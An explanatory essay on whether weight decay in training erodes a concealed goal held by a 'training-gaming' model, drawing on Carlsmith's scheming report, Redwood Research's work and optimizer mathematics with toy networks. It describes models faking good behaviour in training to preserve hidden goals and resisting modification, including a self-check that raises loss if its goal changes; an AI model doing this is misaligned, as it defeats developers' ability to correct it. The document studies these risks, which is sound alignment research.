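# Weight decay and the parts of a neural network that do not affect its outputs

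## Weight decay, training-gaming and the argument that hidden goals erode

Weight decay is a routine part of training neural networks. Each time the training program adjusts the network, it also multiplies the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, by a factor slightly below one. The weights therefore shrink toward zero unless the other adjustments counteract it. Developers use weight decay because it improves training. It also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend, because of the argument that it erodes hidden goals.

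Some alignment researchers worry that a model could hide a goal and behave perfectly in training so that training won't change the goal. One counterargument is that, because the goal makes no difference to the model's scores, nothing in training maintains the weights that encode it, so weight decay should slowly shrink them toward zero. A second counterargument is that weight decay replaces the goal with a different one that produces the same behaviour with smaller weights.

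### How weight decay works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one value inside the network affects the next.

To train the network, a program runs it on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter alone moved a little. The program moves each parameter in the direction that would lower the loss. If the gradient for a parameter is zero, small changes to that parameter make little or no difference to the loss on those examples, so the loss contributes nothing to its update. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, called steps, and the learning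 rate sets how large the steps are. Over many steps, groups of parameters come to work together. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a group that jointly carries out one identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced the optimizer AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly, separately from the step that it takes on the loss. In the form that later papers use, one step for a weight $w$ is

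$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,u_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, and $u_t$ is a direction that the optimizer computes from current and recent gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical coefficient for language models.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, decay multiplies each weight by 0.99 at every step. This learning rate is far too high for a real language model, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. A weight of 2 with no gradient falls to 1.98 after one step and to 1.9602 after two. A second weight also starts at 2 but has $u_t = -0.2$ at each step. Decay takes it down to 1.98, the gradient part adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the weight is back at 2 after every step. Decay acts on both weights at the same rate, but the second holds its value because the gradient part offsets the decay.

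*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers another way to see this. Each step shrinks everything already in the weights by the same factor, so the final weights amount to a weighted average of past updates, in which older updates count for less and less. Whatever the network learned early needs new updates to stay at full strength. A goal that formed during training and was never reinforced by later updates would therefore fade.

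Developers use weight decay for other reasons. They first valued it as a form of regularization, which pulls training toward smaller or simpler solutions. Researchers have since emphasized other benefits. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, find that stronger decay during pretraining leaves a model better able to learn from further training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment on the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. A 124-million-parameter model trained without decay reproduced the loss curve of one trained with a decay coefficient of 0.1, once the experimenters adjusted its learning rate so that the two effective learning rates matched.

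This last result leaves open the possibility that decay does more than adjust the learning rate and also erodes weights that do not affect the loss. The experiment compares losses, and those weights could change quite differently in two runs with identical loss curves.

Changing the optimizer would not obviously remove the issue either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, describe AdamW as the standard optimizer for pretraining and the newer Muon as its challenger. But Muon, as developers now use it, has the same kind of weight decay.

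### Training-gaming and goal-guarding

The vocabulary for hidden goals comes largely from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it leads to something else. Carlsmith uses "training-gaming" to describe a model that understands the process that trains it and deliberately aims to do well by that process's standards (for short, aims at reward). He compares such models to employees who work for good performance reviews, whether because they love good reviews or because they want a raise to buy a nicer house.

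The erosion argument concerns the second type. A training-gamer in this narrower sense is a model that aims for high reward because this serves another goal of its own. That other goal, which the model does not express in training, is its concealed goal.

The usual explanation for why a model with a hidden goal would seek high reward is that doing so protects the goal from training. Carlsmith illustrates this with a toy robot from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The developers train the robot to go to place A, but its long-term goal is to reach place B. If it heads for B during training, it will be modified until it no longer wants to go there. If it goes to A until training ends, it may keep its goal and be free to go to B. This plan assumes what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis, which holds that a model that aims at reward during training ends up with goals it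 would want to see promoted, more so than if it had not aimed at reward.

In the stricter of the hypothesis's two versions, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. In the reasoning behind this version, a model consists of an engine for achieving goals and a slot that holds the current goal. Once the slot holds a goal that makes the model pursue reward, no other goal would score better, so training can only improve the engine.

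Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities can be separated so cleanly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in exchange for billions to give away afterwards. After every brick, a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. It seems more likely that he would come to care about bricks than that he would stay just as altruistic and only get better at stacking.

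The looser version allows the model's goals to keep changing, but much less than they would have otherwise, and not so much that training-gaming becomes pointless. For example, a model whose goal is to make paperclips might turn into one whose goal is to make blue paperclips. By the original goal, this is a loss, because painting them uses resources, but it is still far better than a successor with no interest in paperclips.

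Regularization threatens both versions, in different ways. The argument for crystallization is that no other goal would score better, so the gradient of the loss will not change the slot. But weight decay acts independently of the loss and shrinks the weights of a perfectly adapted goal along with all the others, so strict crystallization needs some further reason for those weights to keep their values. The looser version can tolerate a little decay, depending on how much the goal changes and in what direction. A goal at 95% of its former strength may be good enough for the training-gamer, but a goal that has shrunk to nothing or become an unrelated goal does not preserve the original even in weakened form.

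### The shrinkage argument

Written out as premises, the simpler argument looks like this:

1. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks.
2. It shrinks far enough, in the training that remains, to stop doing its job.
3. The weights that carry a concealed goal receive no gradient that opposes the decay.
4. Nothing else holds those weights in place.

So the concealed goal fades.

Under AdamW, premise 1 is close to a restatement of the formula. Set $u_t$ to zero and only the factor remains.

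Premise 2 depends on how much decay accumulates. After many steps, a weight without gradient keeps a fraction of its value equal to the product of all the decay factors, about $\exp(-\sum_t \eta_t\lambda)$. This product, the cumulative decay, may be close to one or close to zero depending on the training recipe. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that it depends on the learning-rate schedule, because the learning rate multiplies the decay coefficient. Training runs usually lower the learning rate toward the end. When the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, the rate of decay is also a tenth of its peak, and under the modified rule the paper proposes, it would be a hundredth.

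Only weight decay that happens after training-gaming starts counts toward premise 2. A model cannot game its training before it understands that it is in training, and if it understands this only late in the run, much of the decay has already happened.

Premise 3 is the most contested of the four. A commenter on the forum post *Training Trace Priors* summarised the idea behind it as "use it or lose it". *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more careful version. A model that seeks reward only as a means to a long-term goal needs some extra computation to make it seek reward only while doing so serves that goal. If this computation is additional machinery that training never uses, one might expect it to atrophy.

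By definition, a training-gamer behaves well because of its concealed goal, so that goal is not obviously idle. Only the part that would make the model act differently if an opportunity came up looks idle. Redwood Research's version of the argument is about that part, so it is easier to defend than the claim that the whole goal is unused.

A model might also try to make premise 3 false. Carlsmith discusses a model that arranges its reasoning so that it checks its goal and performs badly if the goal has changed. Any erosion of the goal would then raise the loss, and the gradient would counteract the erosion. He thinks this would be hard for models that are not wildly superhuman, partly because training might delete the check, and partly because the check would have to react to very small changes in the goal.

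Premise 4 covers anything else that might keep the weights from changing. Some forms of training penalise a model for differing from an earlier copy of itself, and some freeze the original weights and train only a small addition to them.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that smaller weights mean a weaker goal. This is plausible if a circuit's effect is proportional to the size of its weights, but less so if other parts of the network rescale the circuit's output or if the goal depends on comparing two quantities that shrink together.

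### The replacement argument

The second argument doesn't assume that anything lies unused. It needs these premises instead:

1. Some other goal would produce the same behaviour on everything the model meets in training.
2. The network could implement that goal with a lower parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).
3. A path leads from the present weights to the cheaper ones along which the loss does not rise.

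So decay moves the network along the path, and the cheaper goal takes the place of the concealed one.

A network with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose its output is $w_1 + w_2$, the correct output is always 2, and the weights start at (2, 0). With a decay factor of 0.99, decay takes them to (1.98, 0). The sum is now too low by 0.02, and the gradient, which is the same for both weights, corrects this by adding 0.01 to each, giving (1.99, 0.01). After another step they are at (1.9801, 0.0199). Over many steps they approach (1, 1), where the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. The output is still 2 after every full step. Both weights receive a gradient at every step, so neither is unused, but the network's internal arrangement still changes completely.

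Because the two arguments have different premises, evidence against one can leave the other unaffected. If researchers showed that a training-gamer consults its concealed goal on every input, premise 3 of the shrinkage argument would be false, but the replacement argument would be unaffected. If they showed that every rival goal takes more resources to implement, the replacement argument would fail, but idle weights would still shrink. Shrinkage leaves the model with a weaker goal or none, whereas replacement leaves it with a different goal that may be as strong as the old one. Carlsmith is describing replacement when he says, crediting Katja Grace, that a training-gamer's goal might "float around" among goals that would all motivate the same behaviour.

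The path between the two goals is the hard part of the argument. In the toy network it is a straight line, and the network performs equally well at every point on it. Two goals in a language model may share little machinery, and an even mixture of them might behave worse than either. Premise 3 also does not account for the possibility that the network has to build new parts before it can drop the old ones. If so, its norm must rise before it falls, and weight decay alone will resist the rise. Something else, such as a small improvement in the loss, has to drive that increase.

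### What follows if the arguments hold

Either argument, if correct, would be somewhat reassuring about training-gaming, because a model that plans to behave well until training ends needs its goal to survive until then. A model that expected its goal to erode would also have less reason to start training-gaming. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with baseline methods, would be performing well substantially as a strategy for gaining power. One of his reasons for comfort is that goals might keep changing despite training-gaming.

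This is only limited good news, because neither argument shows that good goals would replace the hidden ones. In Redwood Research's version, the model left after the atrophy pursues reward, or something very close to it, for its own sake. It no longer schemes toward long-term goals, but it isn't aligned either.

The premises also apply to good goals. Loshchilov and Hutter stress that their method decays all weights at the same rate, which would include weights that serve good goals. Suppose that developers produce a model that cares about honesty, then continue training it on tasks where the honest answer is always the one that pleases the rater. If wanting to please the rater takes a lower norm, the replacement argument predicts that the model will drift from the first motive to the second, with no change in behaviour to reveal it. Or suppose that the model would refuse to help someone seize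 power illegally, but no training example involves such a request. To the extent that this refusal depends on weights that serve no other purpose, weight decay would shrink them just as it would shrink the weights behind a concealed goal.

Developers have one advantage over a training-gamer because they can write training examples that require the good goal, which keeps a gradient on the weights behind it. By contrast, a training-gamer that used its concealed goal openly would reveal itself. The developers' examples protect the good goal against shrinkage, but they protect it against replacement only if they also distinguish it from simpler imitations, which is much harder to arrange.

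## What it means for a parameter not to affect the output

The shrinkage argument applies only to weights that receive no gradient. The phrase "weights that do nothing" is broader and covers at least five situations, and weight decay has different consequences in each. A parameter can be unused, rarely triggered, redundant, free in scale or free in content.

Researchers commonly use two tests to check whether a parameter affects the output. The gradient test computes how fast the output would change if the parameter changed slightly. The ablation test sets the parameter to zero and compares the outputs before and after.

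### A small network in which the tests disagree

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three hidden neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2)$$

$$s = h_1 + h_2 - 4h_3$$

The answer is "yes" if the score $s$ is above 0.5, and "no" otherwise. Training uses only two inputs, A = (1, 1) and B = (2, 1), and "yes" is correct for both. The third neuron computes ReLU(−2) on A and ReLU(−1) on B, so it outputs 0 for both. The scores are 2 for A and 4 for B.

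| Weight | Gradient of the score on A, B | Score on A, B without the weight | Answers without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from $h_1$ to the score | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | yes, yes |
| −3, from $x_2$ to $h_3$ | 0, 0 | −2, −4 | no, no |
| −4, from $h_3$ to the score | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | yes, yes |

The weight from $h_1$ has a gradient, but removing it changes neither answer because $h_2$ does the same job. Removing the weight of −3 flips both answers, even though it has no gradient, because it was keeping $h_3$ off. The weight of −4 is the only one that shows no effect in both tests.

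Weight decay scales weights down together, which neither test does. Halving the two weights into $h_3$, to 0.5 and −1.5, makes the neuron compute ReLU(−1) on A and ReLU(−0.5) on B, so it stays off. Decay can therefore shrink the weight of −3 without changing the output on either training example, even though deleting that weight would change both outputs.

Decay can still change the network's answers outside training, as a small example of the shrinkage argument shows. On the input (7, 1), the original network has $h_3 = 4$ and a score of 14 − 16 = −2, so it answers "no". If decay halves all three weights attached to $h_3$ while the gradient keeps the others fixed, the score becomes 14 − 4 = 10 and the answer becomes "yes". Decay has removed a response that never appeared in training, without changing the outputs on A or B at any point.

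The two tests also disagree in less artificial settings. A common cause is saturation, where a function has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the gradient for an input is about 0.034, but removing the input changes the output by 0.993. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), gradient-based estimates of how much a connection matters correlated only weakly with the results of intervening on it ($R^2 = 0.27$). According to *AtP* (2024), gradient estimates miss some components because of saturation and others because effects cancel. These studies intervened on inputs and internal activity, not on weights, but gradients are just as local when taken with respect to weights.

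### Unused and rarely triggered parameters

The test for an unused parameter should be whether the gradient of the output with respect to it is zero on every training input. The gradient of the loss is unsuitable because it may be zero even for weights the network needs, if the network fits its data perfectly. When weight decay shrinks one of those weights, the loss rises and its gradient counteracts the decay. Shrinking an unused parameter doesn't change the loss, so no gradient counteracts the decay.

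In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write the gradient of the output with respect to a weight as the product of two factors, the activation the weight multiplies and how strongly the output responds to the preactivation the weight contributes to. If either factor is zero on some input, so is the gradient. Every weight into or out of a ReLU neuron that never activates therefore has zero gradient, as do the embeddings of vocabulary entries that never occur in the training text. Smooth alternatives to ReLU rarely output exactly zero, so in networks that use them, a gradient described as zero is often just very small.

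Both tests apply only to the current weights, so a weight that has no effect on the output now may have one later. Suppose the output is $w_1 w_2 x$, with $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 0$. The gradient of the output with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2 x = 0$, and removing $w_1$ changes nothing, so $w_1$ has no effect by either test. But the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $w_1 x = 5x$. If a larger output would lower the loss, training increases $w_2$, and once $w_2 = 0.1$ the output is $0.5x$. If weight decay had reduced $w_1$ to 1 by then, the output would be only $0.1x$. If $w_1$ had reached zero while $w_2$ was still zero, both gradients would be zero and training could not make either weight nonzero again.

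Many neurons in real models look unused. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. The paper notes that these neurons may be unable to activate at all, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. No finite sample can settle which explanation is correct. The difference matters here because if a pattern appears even occasionally in training, the neuron that responds to it receives a gradient.

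A parameter is rarely triggered if it affects the output on only a small share of training inputs. Testing for this requires measuring that share, because a single example can be misleading. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that, in a task that probed factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example stayed inactive on all of them.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 pieces, or about 2% of those in use. The true number is probably higher. With only the needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Even so, most of the pieces in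 use seem to be idle at any given position and needed at others.

### Redundant parameters

A redundant parameter does something that another part of the network also does. Removing it alone doesn't change the output, but removing it together with its copies does, so the test for redundancy is to ablate parameters one at a time and then in groups. In the small network, either $h_1$ or $h_2$ can be removed without changing the output, but not both. Each still has a gradient, because many losses keep falling as the score moves further above the threshold.

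*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that deleting any one of several components can leave a network's decision unchanged, even though each of them can flip that decision when an experimenter copies in its activity from another run.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) point out that two components may push the output in opposite directions and cancel, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. They count both components as important, and their method looks for parts whose removal, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

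Deleting one copy is a poor way to predict the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all copies at once. If the weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the score both fell from 1 to 0.2, the score on A would be 0.4 and the answer would be "no". In training, the gradient would counteract the decay well before the weights fell that far. It maintains the copies' combined contribution to the score, but not necessarily each copy's share of it.

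### Parameters that are free in scale

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. A set of weights is free in scale if multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose a layer divides its weights by their norm, or length. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so they become (0.6, 0.8). If they are halved to (1.5, 2), the result is still (0.6, 0.8).

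van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this means for an L2 penalty, a term added to the loss that grows with the sum of squared weights. If $y(\alpha w) = y(w)$ for every positive $\alpha$, shrinking $w$ cannot make the function simpler, because it doesn't change the function at all. What it changes is the effective learning rate. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, and since the weights are also half as long, plain gradient descent now changes their direction four times as fast. In symbols,

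$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\eta / \lVert w \rVert$, and halving the weights only doubles it. In van Laarhoven's experiments on a small image classifier, test error was roughly constant across settings with the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the strength of the weight decay penalty made almost no difference unless it was very large.

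Weight decay does not shrink a weight vector to zero when the vector's length has no effect on the output. As *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) explains, the gradient is then at right angles to the vector. Each gradient step therefore makes the vector longer, just as a hypotenuse is longer than either leg. Decay makes it shorter, and the two effects balance at some equilibrium length.

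All this assumes the weights shrink by the same factor. If only the first weight in the example halves, the result (1.5, 4) normalizes to about (0.35, 0.94), which is a different function. van Laarhoven notes that with layer normalization the invariance holds only if the layer's whole weight matrix scales uniformly. So if a layer contains both a dormant circuit and active ones, normalization does little to protect the dormant one. The gradient maintains the active circuits while weight decay shrinks the dormant one relative to them, and rescaling the whole layer does not restore the proportions.

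### Parameters that are free in content

A parameter is free in content if the network needs it to have some value but several values would do equally well. This can be tested by substituting another value, adjusting other parameters to match if necessary, and comparing the outputs. Ablation is a misleading test because zero may not be one of the acceptable values.

An attention head, the component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, has two matrices that affect the output only through their product, as Bushnaq and colleagues observe in their 2024 paper. Many different pairs of matrices therefore give the same output. If the matrices were single numbers, 6 × 1 and 2 × 3 would be interchangeable. Weight decay would still push the weights toward the second pair, because it penalizes the sum of squares, which is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second.

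Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a larger example in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The trained network represented each input with a group of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 groups. They then built simplified copies of the network with different groupings. The loss was 1.13 times the trained network's with the learned grouping, 1.12 times with a grouping they had designed, and 1.9 times with a random grouping that was not chosen to limit overlaps. Low loss therefore required a grouping with small overlaps, but not the particular one the network had learned.

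The replacement argument assumes that a concealed goal is free in content in this way.

### Circuits that share weights

A goal would presumably depend on a circuit, whereas weight decay shrinks individual weights. The distinction would hardly matter if every circuit had its own weights, but circuits in neural networks seem to share them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as a sentence being about music. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recovers them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works as long as only one is present at a time, because if both equal 1, they cancel and the network loses both. Superposition is therefore useful when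 features are rare enough that they seldom coincide.

There is some evidence of superposition in full-sized models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these measurements concern the final layer, which turns internal values into words, and do not settle what happens in the rest of the network. Weight decay may limit superposition. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, weak decay let the network represent far more features than it had dimensions, while strong decay left it with mainly the most frequent ones.

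Two circuits can share a dimension without sharing any weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that in the original toy model, each weight is part of only one circuit. In the example above, if $x_2$ never occurred in training, its weights would receive no gradient and would decay, even though $x_1$ kept $h$ in constant use. The paper describes such separation as very unlikely in real networks. Beyond the first layer, each activation typically mixes several features, so a weight applied to it gets a gradient whenever any of those features matters.

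Sharing weights with active circuits only partly protects a dormant circuit from decay. In the earlier two-weight network, training holds $w_1 + w_2$ at 2 while decay moves the weights from (2, 0) toward (1, 1). Suppose a dormant circuit depends on the difference, $w_1 - w_2$. The difference falls from 2 to 1.98 to 1.9602, exactly as fast as a single weight with no gradient. Bushnaq and colleagues make the general point in the 2024 paper that decay pushes toward zero any combination of weights that does not affect the output, even if each weight in it does.

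A dormant circuit that depends on $w_1$ alone decays less. Its response falls from 2 to 1 and stops there, because the active circuit depends on the sum, which keeps $w_1$ from falling further. A dormant circuit therefore keeps the part that overlaps with active circuits and loses the rest. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, since a layer with more features than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. If the active features cover every direction in the layer, no combination of weights is entirely free to decay. However, a ReLU may filter out small disturbances and so let some decay go uncorrected.

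For this reason, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a mechanism as a direction in the space of all parameters. Under that definition, whether weight decay can weaken a circuit depends on whether moving the parameters along the circuit's direction changes the loss. The gradients of individual weights may not show this.

| Sense | Does decay shrink it? | Does shrinking it change behaviour? |
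|---|---|---|
| Unused | Yes, with nothing to oppose it | Not on training inputs, but possibly on others |
| Rarely triggered | Yes between triggers, though each trigger can bring a gradient that restores it | Yes, on the inputs that trigger it |
| Redundant | Yes, but the gradient maintains the joint effect of the copies | Not while the remaining copies suffice |
| Free in scale | Yes, down to an equilibrium length | No if all the weights shrink together, though the effective learning rate rises |
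| Free in content | Decay moves it toward a version with a smaller norm | Not on training inputs if the other weights compensate, but possibly on others |

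## How L2 penalties and weight decay act on a weight with little or no gradient

How fast an unused weight shrinks depends on how the optimizer applies the shrinkage. Developers can add an L2 penalty to the loss, which pulls weights toward zero through the gradient, or shrink the weights in a separate step, as AdamW does. The two methods are equivalent with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, the shrinkage rates can differ by a factor of hundreds, and the difference is largest for unused weights.

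### One idle weight under three optimizers

Suppose a weight $w$ starts at 0.02 and has no effect on the loss, the learning rate is $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and the coefficient is $\lambda = 0.1$. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the loss for this weight. The gradient of that term is $\lambda w$, which is initially 0.002.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. The loss itself contributes nothing here, so

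$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

Each step multiplies the weight by 0.999999. Loshchilov and Hutter prove more generally that, under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and weight decay produce identical steps if the penalty coefficient equals the decay per step divided by the learning rate.

Adam is more complicated because it rescales gradients. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of recent squared gradients, and it takes the step

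$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. The division gives weights steps of similar size whether their gradients are large or small. With the penalty inside the gradient, the idle weight's whole gradient is $\lambda w$, which barely changes from one step to the next. So $m \approx \lambda w$, $\sqrt{v} \approx \lambda |w|$, and their ratio is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, and the weight moves toward zero by about one learning rate per step. It falls in a straight line and is gone after about $0.02 / 10^{-5} = 2{,}000$ steps. A coefficient a hundred times smaller would give the same result.

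AdamW computes $m$ and $v$ from the gradient of the loss alone. If a weight's gradient is always zero, both stay at zero, and each step only multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight halves in about $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 693,000 steps when $\eta\lambda = 10^{-6}$.

| Optimizer | Reduction in the first step | Weight after 2,000 steps | Steps to halve the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
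| Gradient descent with L2 penalty | 0.00000002 | 0.01996 | 693,000 |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 0.00001 | about 0 | 1,000 |
| AdamW | 0.00000002 | 0.01996 | 693,000 |

The straight line under Adam depends on three assumptions. First, the loss must add no noise to the gradient, since noise would raise $\sqrt{v}$ and make the penalty's share of the step smaller. Second, the penalty gradient must stay well above $\epsilon$, which here holds until the weight is close to $10^{-7}$. Third, $v$ must average over only a few recent steps. It averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$ that is 20 steps, and the approximation is good. At the common default of 0.999 it is 1,000 steps, so $v$ still includes the larger gradients from when the weight was bigger, and the weight falls more slowly. If the averages start at zero, about a quarter of the weight remains after 2,000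 steps and about 7% after 3,000.

Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks weights in active use much more slowly than idle ones. If a weight's gradient from the loss is typically around 0.2, then $\sqrt{v}$ is also around 0.2, and the penalty moves the weight by only $0.002/0.2$, or 1%, of a learning rate per step. An idle weight of the same size shrinks a hundred times faster. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, as a result, Adam with an L2 penalty prunes features that respond to few inputs in image networks. Some of this disparity would persist with AdamW, according to the paper, because Adam tends to learn more of these selective features. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) finds that the size at which weights settle during long training depends on the size of the gradients when Adam uses an L2 penalty, but not with AdamW.

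Adam with an L2 penalty would suit the shrinkage argument far better than AdamW, because it removes idle weights quickly and has little effect on the others. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty but called it "weight decay", so an old experiment in which "weight decay" quickly removed unused weights may be weak evidence about AdamW.

The same coefficient can shrink an idle weight at different rates in different implementations. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm, each step multiplies the weight by 1 minus the product of the coefficient and a schedule multiplier, regardless of the base learning rate. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a multiplier of 1, this would halve the weight in about seven steps. Wang and Aitchison (2024) note in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* that the major libraries instead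 multiply the coefficient by the learning rate.

### How much gradient holds a weight in place

Few weights in a trained network have a gradient of exactly zero on every input, so it matters how much gradient is enough to stop the decay. Under AdamW, a weight stays where it is when the step from the loss cancels the decay:

$$-\eta u = \eta\lambda w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u = -\lambda w$$

Here $u$ is Adam's ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$, averaged over many steps. It is roughly the mean gradient divided by the root mean square (RMS) of the gradient, which measures its typical size and includes any noise. So the condition is

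$$\frac{|\text{mean gradient}|}{\text{RMS gradient}} = \lambda |w| = 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$$

with the gradient pointing in the direction that makes the weight larger.

Under AdamW, the weight can hold its size if the consistent part of its gradient is only one five-hundredth of the gradient's typical size. The gradient's absolute size hardly matters, because AdamW normalizes the gradient of the loss but not the decay. Suppose the weight has so little influence that its gradient is only $10^{-6}$, but the sign is the same at every step. The ratio of the consistent part to the typical size is then about 1, which is 500 times what the weight needs, so the weight would grow. An L2 penalty requires a much larger gradient, whether the optimizer is plain gradient descent or Adam, because the optimizer adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before doing anything else. In this example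 the penalty's gradient would be 0.002, which is 2,000 times the loss gradient, so the weight would shrink.

Rare gradients can also be enough to offset decay. If the weight receives one gradient and then none for a long time, that gradient keeps moving it for a while, because the averages $m$ and $v$ fade gradually. If $m$ retains 90% of its value at each step ($\beta_1 = 0.9$) and $\beta_2$ is 0.95, the movements add up to about 5.8 learning rates. Decay removes 0.002 learning rates per step, so one gradient offsets about 2,900 steps of decay. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the total is about 32 learning rates, which offsets about 16,000 steps. Each step covers a whole batch of examples, so the inputs that use the weight can be very rare.

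Noise makes a weight decay further because it raises the RMS of the gradient without raising the mean. If the consistent part of the gradient is $10^{-6}$ and the noise is $10^{-3}$, the ratio of mean to RMS is 0.001, half of what it takes to hold a weight at 0.02. The required ratio falls as the weight shrinks, and at 0.01 it is only 0.001, so the weight settles there instead of continuing to zero. Often the mean gradient also grows as the weight shrinks, because the loss starts to rise, and the weight then settles at a higher value.

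The same condition puts a ceiling on weights. Adam's ratio cannot stay much above 1, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ no gradient can hold a weight much above 10. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the optimizer computes each gradient on the full dataset, that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and that the learning rate never rises but still adds up to infinity over the run. If AdamW converges under these assumptions, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss subject to

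$$\max_i |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For every weight strictly inside the bound, those conditions require the gradient of the loss to be zero, just as they would without decay. An L2 penalty, by contrast, leads to smaller weights and a slightly higher loss. A gradient that goes to zero can still hold a weight against decay, because its mean and RMS can both approach zero while their ratio stays at 0.002. Xie and Li prove the exact holding condition in a lemma, which states that the average update, weighted by the learning rate, equals $-\lambda$ times the final weight. For an unused weight every update is zero, so by the lemma its final value must be zero.

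Real training meets these assumptions only roughly. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer language model with weight decay coefficients of 1 and 2. The largest weights stayed near or below the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 when $\beta_2$ was 0.95 or the two averages had equal memory, but not with the default settings. Xie and Li also expect large gradient noise to keep weights from reaching the limit. A weight of 0.02 is so far below the limit of 10 that none of this affects it much. The holding condition matters more for the shrinkage argument, because it means the weights behind a concealed goal must be almost perfectly idle for AdamW to shrink them to zero.

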